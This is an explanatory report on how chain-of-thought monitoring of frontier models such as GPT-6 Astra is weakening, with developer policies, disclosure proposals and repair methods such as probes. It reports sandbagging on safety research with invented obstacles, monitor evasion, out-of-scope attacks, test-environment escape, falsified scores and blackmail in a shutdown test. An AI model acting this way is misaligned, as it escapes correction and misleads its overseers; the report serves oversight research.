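A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token, while a standard transformer runs each layer once. It reuses the same weights, so it gains depth without becoming larger, but each token takes more computation.

The hypothetical 60-layer model from earlier has room for six dependent steps of a plan in one pass. If it runs its middle 20 layers three times, the pass becomes 100 layers deep and has room for ten steps. The model then has to use the text only for plans with more than ten dependent steps.

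Latent reasoning feeds activations back into the model in place of written tokens, which lets the model do much more reasoning before it writes anything. With 1,000 such rounds, the invented model could take 6,000 dependent steps before writing a word. Davies and Bearman note that research models already reason this way and that no company has confirmed using it in a frontier model. They expect commercial pressure to try it, because text carries less information than activations and reasoning without text could make models cheaper and more capable.

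In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses a looped design, citing a person with knowledge of its development. The LessWrong commentary and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* both treat this as fact. But Davies and Bearman, whose paper covers developments through October, write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it, so the report should count as credible but unconfirmed.

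Several researchers initially went further than the report and feared that Astra had largely stopped reasoning in text. At least one softened his view after Pachocki said the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI staff explicitly denied that Astra uses "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in internal states. Pachocki's statement and the staff's denial are both compatible with Astra using a short loop.

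A loop would probably have a modest effect at this depth, similar to adding layers. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the rise in Astra's controllability. But a loop would be expected to affect mainly no-CoT capability, which OpenAI found rose together with controllability, so the finding about controllability doesn't fully settle whether architecture contributed to the rise in no-CoT capability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is more worried that a company that has made a short loop work could lengthen it, and that outsiders would have trouble telling.

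### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. OpenAI measured it by replaying more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with simulated tools and reading the resulting CoTs. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo's rates are probably much higher because its scenarios tempt a model to misbehave, which makes them easier to recognise as tests than ordinary coding work.

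OpenAI also looks for a narrower behaviour it calls oversight gaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. Astra was sometimes above Sol on this measure and sometimes below.

All these figures cover only what a model writes. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognises a test without mentioning it, it is counted as unaware, and such omissions become more likely as CoTs get shorter. A future fall in the measured rate of test awareness could therefore mean that models had become less suspicious or that they had stopped writing about their suspicions. Activation monitoring might help to distinguish the two. For Astra, at least, written signs of test awareness were still increasing.

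### Reasons for less alarm

Much of the evidence on evasion comes from models that were told to evade monitoring. A model that can disguise its reasoning on request won't necessarily do so unprompted. In a UK AISI simulation of difficult cybersecurity tasks, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted scope without being told to. It still wrote about the limits of that scope, including in every run of a subset chosen as likely to go wrong, so a monitor would have had plenty to read in that simulation.

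A result from the decoy test weakens this reassurance. OpenAI told Astra to carry out the attack and, in one condition, simply mentioned that a monitor was reading its CoT. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor, which had previously caught 100% of attacks, caught substantially fewer. The same kind of notice made little difference in the test with dangerous-knowledge questions.

The other finding involved no instruction to misbehave. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes an OpenAI report that Astra had abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles during safety research. In a follow-up experiment with matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. In most of the original sessions,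 the CoT contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic, and thought Astra might find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them. Even if that is right, the monitors missed behaviour that OpenAI would have wanted to know about.

Longer reasoning also offers some protection. UK AISI found that Astra's control over its CoT diminished significantly as its reasoning got longer. In one of OpenAI's evasion tests, Astra was also more likely to reveal its hidden task when it was allowed to reason for longer. This should make long, complicated plans the hardest to hide. But improvements in no-CoT capability weaken this protection, because a model that needs less written reasoning for a given plan will reach those lengths less often.

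Finally, Astra seems to misbehave less than Sol. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misalignment 34 times and Sol 73 times, out of 54,218 tasks each. If the flags are independent, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap persisted when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown evaluation awareness. This result was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra despite its lower monitorability.

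But the flags come from a monitor that reads the CoT, so a less revealing model would also be flagged less often. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, the two models would be equally bad only if it caught 42% of Astra's. A difference in detection seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because some of the flagged behaviour, such as deleting data, is visible in a model's actions. In one of Apollo's scenarios, where testers could count false data labels without a monitor, Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%. Apollo still declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

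A model that misbehaves less often can still have more undetected misbehaviour if the monitor misses a larger share of it. Suppose Sol does something seriously wrong in 150 of every 100,000 tasks and the monitor misses 10% of those cases, or 15. If Astra does so in 70 of every 100,000 but the monitor misses 30%, 21 cases go undetected.

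## What have developers and policymakers done as monitorability weakens?

The leading developers have reported that their models are getting harder to monitor and have kept releasing them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the same day it disclosed a substantial fall in monitorability, and nothing in its framework required it to decide otherwise. Researchers have since proposed disclosures that would make such a fall easier to track. Laws have mostly addressed other matters, such as how much computing power a developer uses in training.

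### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by their capabilities in three areas. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for AI self-improvement. None of these ratings depends on how well anyone can monitor the model, and the framework has no threshold for deception. A fall in monitorability therefore could not block the release by itself.

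Monitorability could still have mattered indirectly. At the Critical level, OpenAI had to guard against attackers using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had requested. To guard against the second, OpenAI says it needs a high standard of alignment, reinforced by safeguards that quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions. Detection is harder when a model is less monitorable. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based partly on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership judged them sufficient. But the framework sets no minimum detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how far monitorability would have had to fall to change that judgement.

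OpenAI justified the release by pointing to Astra's behaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. The release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence because testers don't need to read a model's CoT to see whether it attacked the wrong target.

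UK AISI, the British government's testing body, got a less reassuring result from a similar set-up. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. UK AISI couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was simulated had affected its behaviour. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. There is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but much weaker evidence that it behaves well enough to need less monitoring.

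OpenAI also strengthened its other safeguards. Inside the company, it encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model), tightened isolation, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. It paused work that didn't comply. For customers, it added real-time monitoring of every use of Astra that involves tools, which it says requires significant computing power.

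Encryption and isolation don't depend on the CoT, but the new monitor reads it alongside the model's actions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* contrasts OpenAI's promise of "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" with its finding that such monitoring works less well on Astra. The promise still has substance because monitors with access to actions were much better at detecting sabotage in OpenAI's tests than CoT-only monitors. But the near-perfect results came from a monitor specialised for the test. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, and OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch covert sandbagging.

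### A limit without a number

OpenAI says in its system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment generalisation, meaning that good behaviour carries over to situations the model wasn't trained on. This commitment could become a rule. OpenAI promised in the card to give more detail in the coming months, but its November post on managing frontier risk didn't set a limit.

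OpenAI's statements suggest that the limit could soon matter. The company expects that similar declines in future generations would leave it significantly less confident that it can detect many forms of misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist warned of "unchecked alien intelligence". The LessWrong commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year monitoring will very probably be unable to serve its current purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded CoT monitors more successfully than its predecessor in some tests, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this brought it closer to the limit.

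### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind reported a milder problem with Gemini 4 Argon. Davies and Bearman report that Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro did at the same length. A trigger based on controllability would therefore have missed whatever made Argon harder to monitor.

DeepMind's framework didn't require the company to hold Argon back for this reason either. DeepMind could consider a fall in monitorability in the risk assessment after a model reaches the stealth threshold, but the framework doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

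Anthropic's results are mixed. Its system card of 1 September 2026 reports that, with the prompt that worked best, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its CoT than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also scores "unfaithful thinking" in an automated audit of its models' behaviour. Davies and Bearman say that the audits consistently find some unfaithful thinking, but that the more powerful models are improving on this measure.

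Anthropic's published safety argument depends less on CoT monitoring than the other two companies' arguments seem to, as Redwood Research noted about Anthropic's risk report. A fall in monitorability would therefore weaken that argument less and put less pressure on Anthropic to change course.

### What a usable trigger would look like

A trigger is a rule that turns a measurement into a decision. It needs a metric, a threshold, a measurement schedule, and a consequence. Here is an invented example.

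*Before a new model gets tools inside the company, testers run 300 sabotage attempts past the production monitor, with its false positive rate held at 0.01%. If the monitor catches fewer than 90%, the model may run only in a sealed sandbox until it passes a repeat test.*

An auditor could check the metric (the share of attempts caught), the threshold (90%), the schedule (once before each model gets tools), and the consequence (confinement to the sandbox).

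Even this rule leaves some room for argument. If the monitor catches 270 of the 300 attempts, its measured rate is exactly 90%, but the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

so the true rate could plausibly be below 87%. A company that wants to be confident of clearing 90% would need to catch about 280. The rule should say which of these counts as a pass, because a company under pressure to release will prefer the generous reading.

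The threshold should also be a fixed number. Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor, and a rule based on that comparison can permit a large decline over several models. If each model may score up to five percentage points below the last, a detection rate of 95% can fall to 70% in five generations without anyone breaking the rule.

Choosing the metric is harder. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol when the monitor could read the models' CoT and easier when it couldn't, so a company could truthfully report progress or decline depending on which result it published. The rule should probably use the set-up the company runs in production, with separate thresholds for sabotage and sandbagging so that a good result on one can't offset a bad result on the other.

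| Developer | Metric | Threshold | Schedule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitorability suite and evasion tests | "A limit", with no published figure | During training and before deployment | Won't accept further decline without new evidence on alignment |
| Google DeepMind | Legibility, controllability and monitor performance | None for monitorability | Reported for Argon; periodic risk assessments at the tracked level | More safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
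| Anthropic | Faithfulness, legibility, controllability and monitor performance | No published figure | Reported in system cards | None tied to a monitorability score |

All three companies have metrics and publish at least some results when they release a model. OpenAI is closest to having a trigger, but it promises only what it won't accept, without specifying whether it would delay a release, restrict the model or return to an earlier version. DeepMind's abandoned Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 was better structured in one respect, because a model reached it when monitoring could no longer support the safety case, but it also lacked a numerical threshold.

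### From good intentions to disclosure

The early proposals required very little of developers. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability and invest in CoT monitoring alongside existing safety methods, but a company can do both and still accept a large loss of monitorability.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum made more specific recommendations. It said developers should create standard monitorability evaluations, report the results in model cards, and use the scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. It also said that, all else equal, they should prefer architectures that need a CoT for long chains of reasoning until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals. But the Forum added that other considerations may override several of its arguments and recommendations. OpenAI measured Astra's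 monitorability, published the results and released the model, which is compatible with these norms.

Davies and Bearman ask developers to disclose a fixed set of facts about each model, with one indicator for each of the five conditions in their chain.

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Third-party access and architecture | Raw CoTs for qualified outsiders, plus design details they can check |
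| Naturalness | Average legibility from 0 to 4, scored by an AI grader calibrated against people |
| Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test, before and after the later stages of training |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor, and how the tested monitor differs from the one in production |
| Uplift | Monitor performance with actions only, CoT only, and both |

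They started with 21 candidate indicators and scored each from one to five on how informative it is, whether a method for measuring it exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how willing a developer would be to publish it. They generally picked the best candidate for each condition, so a selected indicator could score lower than one rejected for another condition. Naturalness tied at 18 points with a measure of how much the CoT covers, and uplift tied at 16 with compute used per reasoning token. They broke both ties by choosing the more direct measure.

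They made an exception for details of a model's architecture, which scored lower than access to its CoT. They included both because a model could keep producing a CoT while doing more of its reasoning elsewhere. Outsiders still can't establish whether the reports about Astra's looped design are true, which shows why these details matter.

The scores involve much personal judgement. The scale defines only scores of one and five, and one author assigned the scores and a second reviewed them. About ten outside researchers then commented on the top candidates. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that the close calls are only indicative. Their choice of subjects for disclosure seems sensible even if the exact ranking is unreliable.

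### What the audit found

Davies and Bearman assessed the system cards and research of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against the five indicators, using disclosures up to mid-October 2026. Each company got a full mark for disclosure on uplift and partial marks on the other four indicators. A partial mark typically means a company reported on only one method or domain, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

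The researchers conclude that reporting the full set of indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each one, but this is true only if partial reports count. No company has fully disclosed naturalness, faithfulness, detection or third-party access, which are probably harder to disclose than uplift. Even for uplift, the companies use different tasks and measures, so readers can't tell whose monitor gains the most from the CoT.

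An outside evaluator can't track a trend if it can see the CoT of one model but not the next. The Astra system card includes a small example. Apollo Research wanted to know whether Astra recognised tests more often than earlier models did, but it had no access to the CoT of Sol, the more recent predecessor, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could see its CoT on two of them.

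Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators inside the companies or through an independent verification organisation. They also want regular reports, quarterly or with each new model. Reporting only at release would miss models that a company uses internally for months. The hypothetical trigger above avoids this gap because it requires testing before the model gets tools.

### Proposals after Astra

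A week after Astra's release, Greenblatt, Westover and Finnveden of Redwood Research published a proposal about model architecture. As Davies and Bearman describe it, developers would report each model's opaque serial depth, which is its capacity for hidden computation, and have outsiders verify it. They would also state in a published policy which architectures could reduce monitorability, what evidence would show that they don't, and how they would weigh lost monitorability against better performance. Companies would then have to state their priorities before they had a finished, profitable model to defend.

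Shah and Dragan want more scrutiny of training practices that might make a CoT opaque. They also propose that developers preserve transparent architectures, through their own commitments or possibly through regulation. A developer that moves away from CoT would have to show that monitorability hasn't fallen. That developer would also have the best access to the evidence.

An earlier report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in September 2025, examined policy options for preserving monitorability. Davies and Bearman cite it to support the claims that companies have competitive reasons to stop making models reason in natural language, but that transparency can give them reputational reasons to keep natural-language reasoning and help them coordinate.

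### What the law covers

Current rules for advanced AI mostly focus on training. According to *Beyond Training*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Neither threshold imposes any duty on inference, when a trained model writes its CoT and acts. Two models trained with the same amount of compute would fall on the same side of either threshold but could differ greatly in how easy they are to monitor.

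*Beyond Training* lists CoT monitorability among 20 mechanisms that governments or companies could use to govern inference. It rates how ready each one is, and a second person independently rated seven of them. The raters disagreed on two of the seven, including CoT monitorability, which the second rater rated one step more cautiously. The survey also finds that none of the 20 would be adequate against an uncooperative, highly capable state that runs the model itself.

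Some legal duties cover the kind of threat that CoT monitoring is meant to address. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, when they pose a risk of circumventing oversight. However, the framework doesn't set a minimum standard for monitoring.

American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep, according to LaRoche (2026) in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. If so, a company could report an attack on time after deleting the CoTs that explained it.

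O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make systems more capable if doing so makes them less scrutable, meaning harder for people to examine. They start from a series of incidents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, a false tip that Anthropic agents submitted to a real police department, and a case in which Google's Gemini escaped a test environment and hacked several companies.

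The Hugging Face investigation gives their argument some support. Investigators could say why the agents attacked because the agents had written down their reasons. With only a log of actions, it would have been much harder to tell a deliberate attack from a confused attempt to finish a task. A court or regulator deciding what a developer should have foreseen would face the same difficulty.

Senator Chris Van Hollen questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about Astra and called for an assessment of the risks from its capabilities. This political oversight does not require developers to keep their models monitorable.

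### Objections and replies

A company that delays a model because it is hard to monitor may lose customers to one that doesn't. Davies and Bearman reply that disclosure restricts only what companies report, places a fairly small burden on them, and lets each company see whether its rivals are still preserving monitorability. But they concede that Astra shows a weakness in this reply, because OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability, attracted considerable criticism, and released the model anyway. Their argument about coordination also covers only American developers, so it gives an American company no assurance about foreign competitors. A binding threshold would need wider coverage to remove the competitive disadvantage.

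Sharing raw CoTs could expose trade secrets, since competitors could train their own models on them, and could reveal dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Architectural details are also valuable. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share them with outside evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of leaks. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Companies in a pilot risk assessment have already given METR access to internal models and raw CoTs under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has also said it may share raw CoTs when a specific assurance objective justifies it.

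In this compromise, Davies and Bearman mostly leave out indicators of what causes monitorability to fall, such as optimisation pressure, because outsiders often can't verify them and companies are unlikely to disclose their training methods. As a result, the public might learn that a model had become harder to monitor without learning whether the developer could have prevented it.

Once a score affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to game it. Davies and Bearman respond by specifying what companies should report without prescribing the test, and by using several indicators so that an inflated score on one might look inconsistent with the others. But if each company can choose its own test, it can choose an easy one, and the results remain as hard to compare as they are today. An outside body could deal with both gaming and poor comparability by running the same unpublished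 tests on every company's models, though only if it had the access that Davies and Bearman want.

A company required to keep its models' reasoning readable could end up with fluent CoTs that have little influence on the models' decisions. This may be the most serious objection to such a requirement, because the company would appear to have succeeded. Anwar and colleagues have already trained models whose CoTs scored well for legibility while monitors became less accurate.

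The faithfulness tests are meant to catch this. A tester could check whether the invoice agent needs its CoT by deleting the passage where it traces the rounding error and letting it continue. If the agent repairs the bug just as well, it probably didn't need the passage. The tester could also reword the CoT without changing its apparent meaning. If the agent then does worse, the original wording may have carried information that an ordinary reader couldn't see. Davies and Bearman want companies to report both kinds of test, along with tests for reasons made up after the fact, because no single test detects every kind of failure.

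Developers would also use uplift to decide whether the chain of thought is still worth preserving. If the uplift shrinks, they should reconsider how much they are willing to give up to keep reasoning readable.

OpenAI accepts that monitorability need not come from the CoT, and suggests that activation monitoring, "confessions" (in which a model reports its own misbehaviour) or a combination of methods could maintain it. A rule that protects readable text could therefore keep developers relying on a failing method. A rule that protects monitorability in general would allow for other methods, but it needs a measure that applies to all of them. The detection rate is the obvious candidate, since naturalness, faithfulness and uplift all concern the CoT, but developers still have no common test for it.

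## What research could repair or replace it?

Researchers have several partial repairs and substitutes for CoT monitoring, but none can yet provide the evidence the frameworks expect from it, in time to act, that a capable model isn't planning against its overseers. Training can make a damaged model's reasoning more informative again, and methods that read internal states have found signs of hidden goals in test models. Most of these results come from tests on models in which researchers had planted the flaws.

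Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for UK AISI and concluded in *Loss of Oversight* that the newer methods aren't mature enough to make up for what current oversight is likely to lose. A method may show what a model did but not what it planned, produce results too late, or stop working on a model that knows about it.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Penalising suspicious thoughts can teach a model to hide them. Anwar and colleagues instead reward a CoT for how much a reader can learn from it about the output that follows. This training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. Developers also don't need labelled examples of misbehaviour, which helps because they can't list in advance everything a model might do wrong.

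They try to raise conditional mutual information, which measures how much reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. They estimate it as follows.

1. The model attempts the same prompt n times, producing n CoTs (z₁ to zₙ) and n outputs (o₁ to oₙ).
2. For each output, the software calculates how probable the model finds it after its own CoT, and after each of the other CoTs.
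3. A CoT earns more reward the more it raises the probability of its own output above the average across all n CoTs.

If x is the prompt and |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens, the reward is

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) × [ln p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) × Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

Suppose the invoice agent makes four attempts. In one CoT it decides to change the expected value, and the probability that it then edits the test file is 0.8. In the other three it traces the rounding error, and the probability of the same edit is 0.1 after each. The average is 0.275, so the reward for the revealing CoT is ln(0.8 / 0.275) ≈ 1.07, before the division by length. If all four CoTs had been "I'll sort this out", the edit would have been equally likely after each and the reward would have been zero.

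A model could also score well by inventing a private code, such as one where "hmm" comes before cheating and "right" comes before honest work. The text would then predict the output perfectly, but no reader would know what it meant. To discourage this, the researchers penalise the model for changing what it does after a given CoT, such as starting to cheat after "hmm" when it didn't before. They also cap the reward for CoTs that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

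The method was tested on three models with damaged reasoning. The compressed model regained less than half of its lost monitorability on two of the three question sets, although the paper's abstract puts the recovery at "most or all". The second model had learned to cheat on Python tasks and hide it.

| Version of the model | Cheated | Solved the task properly | Cheating the monitor caught | Other attempts flagged |
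|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method reduced undetected cheating from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Without the penalty, the model cheated even less, but on more than two thirds of tasks it neither cheated nor solved the problem.

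The third model had learned from invented documents to deny product defects. Before the repair, it denied the defect in 55.6% of the conversations where there was one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the repair, it denied the defect in 24.5% of them, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Undetected denials therefore fell from about a third of these conversations to under 2%.

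The method also helped a small model that nobody had damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the CoT and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, reaching 70% to 75%. The gain is useful, but a monitor with that accuracy would still make far too many mistakes to decide by itself whether an agent may continue.

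Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning affected the answer. In the compressed model, the share of CoTs with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 37% to 42%. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this is only weak evidence that the repair avoids producing fluent text with little influence on the answer.

The reward favours reasoning that predicts the action, even if it leaves out the motive, and this gap matters for detecting deception. "I'll change the expected value to 12.05" predicts the edit just as well as a longer version that adds "they probably won't check", but a monitor looking for deceptive intent needs the added words. In their earlier theoretical paper, Anwar and colleagues showed that monitoring requires some mutual information between CoT and output, but that this isn't enough, since a monitor may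 fail to extract what the text contains.

Frontier models also lose monitorability in ways the experiments didn't reproduce. GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor partly because it writes less. The method tends to lengthen CoTs, so the repair would cost money. To fill the role in the frameworks, the method would have to restore a monitor's ability to catch behaviour that nobody planted in a frontier model, including sandbagging, and the gain would have to last through later training. Anwar and colleagues say they haven't tested stronger agents or further training.

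### Keeping the reasoning in text

A developer can also try to keep the reasoning from leaving the text. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how training can drive it out even when graders see only the output. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a safe-looking CoT makes a safe-looking output more likely. When the grader rewards the output, training reinforces the CoT that led to it. Spillover from the answer to the CoT makes the problem worse. The paper introduces two mitigations and reports that they improved both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. If that holds for frontier models, developers could adopt the mitigations without giving up performance for monitorability.

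Other training choices seem to trade monitorability for performance. Xiong and colleagues found that letting models use a longer context during reinforcement learning may reduce the gains in monitorability even when it improves performance. Training on excessively hard tasks brought negligible gains compared with training on tasks of medium difficulty. A developer optimizing only for capability could therefore easily pick settings that are worse for monitoring.

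Changes to the architecture could go further. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes teaching a model to end its forward pass early on tokens that are easy to predict. If the invented 60-layer model, which uses ten layers for each step of a plan, stopped after 20 layers, it could take only two dependent steps before writing something, instead of six. The researchers expected this to improve monitorability and were looking for collaborators to continue the work. A likely weakness is that the model would still use its full depth on tokens that are hard to predict, and could do its hidden reasoning there. A convincing test would compare two equally capable models and show that the one with shortened passes can do much less without a CoT.

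*Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers keep text-based reasoning and memory where possible, and that they keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. The second recommendation is in tension with Anwar and colleagues' method, which trains the CoT in order to repair it. A developer using that method would need another source of evidence, untouched by the training and unlikely to fail for the same reasons, to check whether the repair had worked.

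### Probes and the shortage of known deception

The obvious candidate for that second source is the model's activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe. At a given token, the model's state in one layer is a list of numbers, h₁ to h_d. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

Researchers find the weights and the constant b by fitting the probe to examples with labels such as "deceptive" or "honest". A probe needs very little computation, so a developer can run one on every token and get an alert before the model acts. Jordan Taylor, who led the *Loss of Oversight* study, says probes are starting to be used in production.

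Probes have outperformed text monitors in some tests. In Anwar and colleagues' experiment on harmful requests, a probe predicted unsafe responses more accurately than either CoT monitor on all three benchmarks. After the repair, the probe reached 80% balanced accuracy on one benchmark, while the better monitor reached 75%. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, so the comparison may favor it.

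It is less clear that probes detect anything the text doesn't show. Li and colleagues trained probes to recognise whether a model's reasoning about insecure code contained particular steps, such as tracing where data goes. The probes' AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was between 0.84 and 0.98. Classifiers that read only the text did about as well. The model was rereading its own reasoning in that experiment, so the probes may have detected just the words. Such a probe would fail along with the CoT. Anwar and colleagues' repair improved both the probe and the monitors, which also suggests that the two are linked.

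Researchers have very few verified examples of the deception they want to detect, because labeling one requires knowing that the model was deceiving and not just wrong. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes two workarounds. Deception probes learn from true and false statements written by models, and sandbagging probes learn from transcripts in which researchers told a model to underperform. Neither set includes a capable model choosing to deceive its overseers, so a probe could learn to detect falsehood or obedience and miss real deception.

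Testing a probe takes verified examples too. A developer that wants 95% confidence that its probe catches at least 90% of deceptive cases needs 29 independent examples, and the probe must catch every one (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The number is small, but the probe must not have learned from any of these examples, and ideally a CoT monitor would miss them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face produced hundreds of transcripts of agents misbehaving, but those agents mostly wrote down what they were doing. Their transcripts could show that a probe works, but would be poor evidence that it works when the CoT doesn't reveal the misbehavior. Labeling new examples will also get harder as CoTs become less informative, if researchers rely on the CoT to establish what a model intended.

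### Turning activations into words

Some methods try to describe a model's internal states in words, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced one called the Jacobian lens. The Anthropic team applied it mainly to Claude models.

The lens relies on a measurement that researchers make once for each layer. Over a thousand prompts, they calculate how a small change in that layer's activations would alter the model's final layer, at the same token and at every later one. They average the results into a single matrix, J. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and pass the result through the model's usual output step, W:

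lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

"Norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns them into probabilities, which gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to output at some point, averaged over many contexts. The model may never output them in the current context.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the patterns the lens detects, called the J-space, hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the J-space's contents, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. This resembles the necessity argument for CoT monitoring. If a model can't carry out a silent plan of several steps without using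 the J-space, someone reading it has a chance of seeing the plan.

Several results bear directly on deception. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The lens can therefore reveal test awareness that a model leaves out of its text, which a count based on CoTs can't do. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared as the model typed false values into a score file, though a monitor that saw only the edit might also have caught the falsification.

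Gurnee and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They ran four versions of it on 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" in the readout at the start of the response.

| Training so far | Words related to deception |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training only | Essentially none |
| Added: documents describing how to cheat | Many |
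| Added: reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to cheat | More |
| Added: safety training, which removed some of the misbehaviour | Fewer, but still present |

The signal appeared before the model wrote any code, early enough for a developer to stop it. A second model was trained to exploit biases in its reward system and conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared even when its prompt was a simple multiplication, but never in a version without the hidden objective.

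The lens's word lists can be hard to interpret. "Fake" meant that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a staged scenario, but in the cheating model it seemed to reflect an intention to deceive. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the technique. Tests on 40 prompts can't show how often suspicious words appear during millions of harmless sessions, which a developer would need to know to use the lens as a monitor.

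Other methods train a second language model to describe the first model's activations in whole sentences. These descriptions would be easier to read than a list of words but harder to trust, because they could be fluent but wrong. To check them, researchers would again need cases where they already knew what the first model's activations represented.

Models have only limited control over the J-space so far. Gurnee and colleagues told a Claude model not to think about a concept while it copied out a sentence. The forbidden concept still reached the top five words in nearly every trial across 40 concepts. CoT controllability was also very low at the start of 2026, but it rose sharply within a few model generations.

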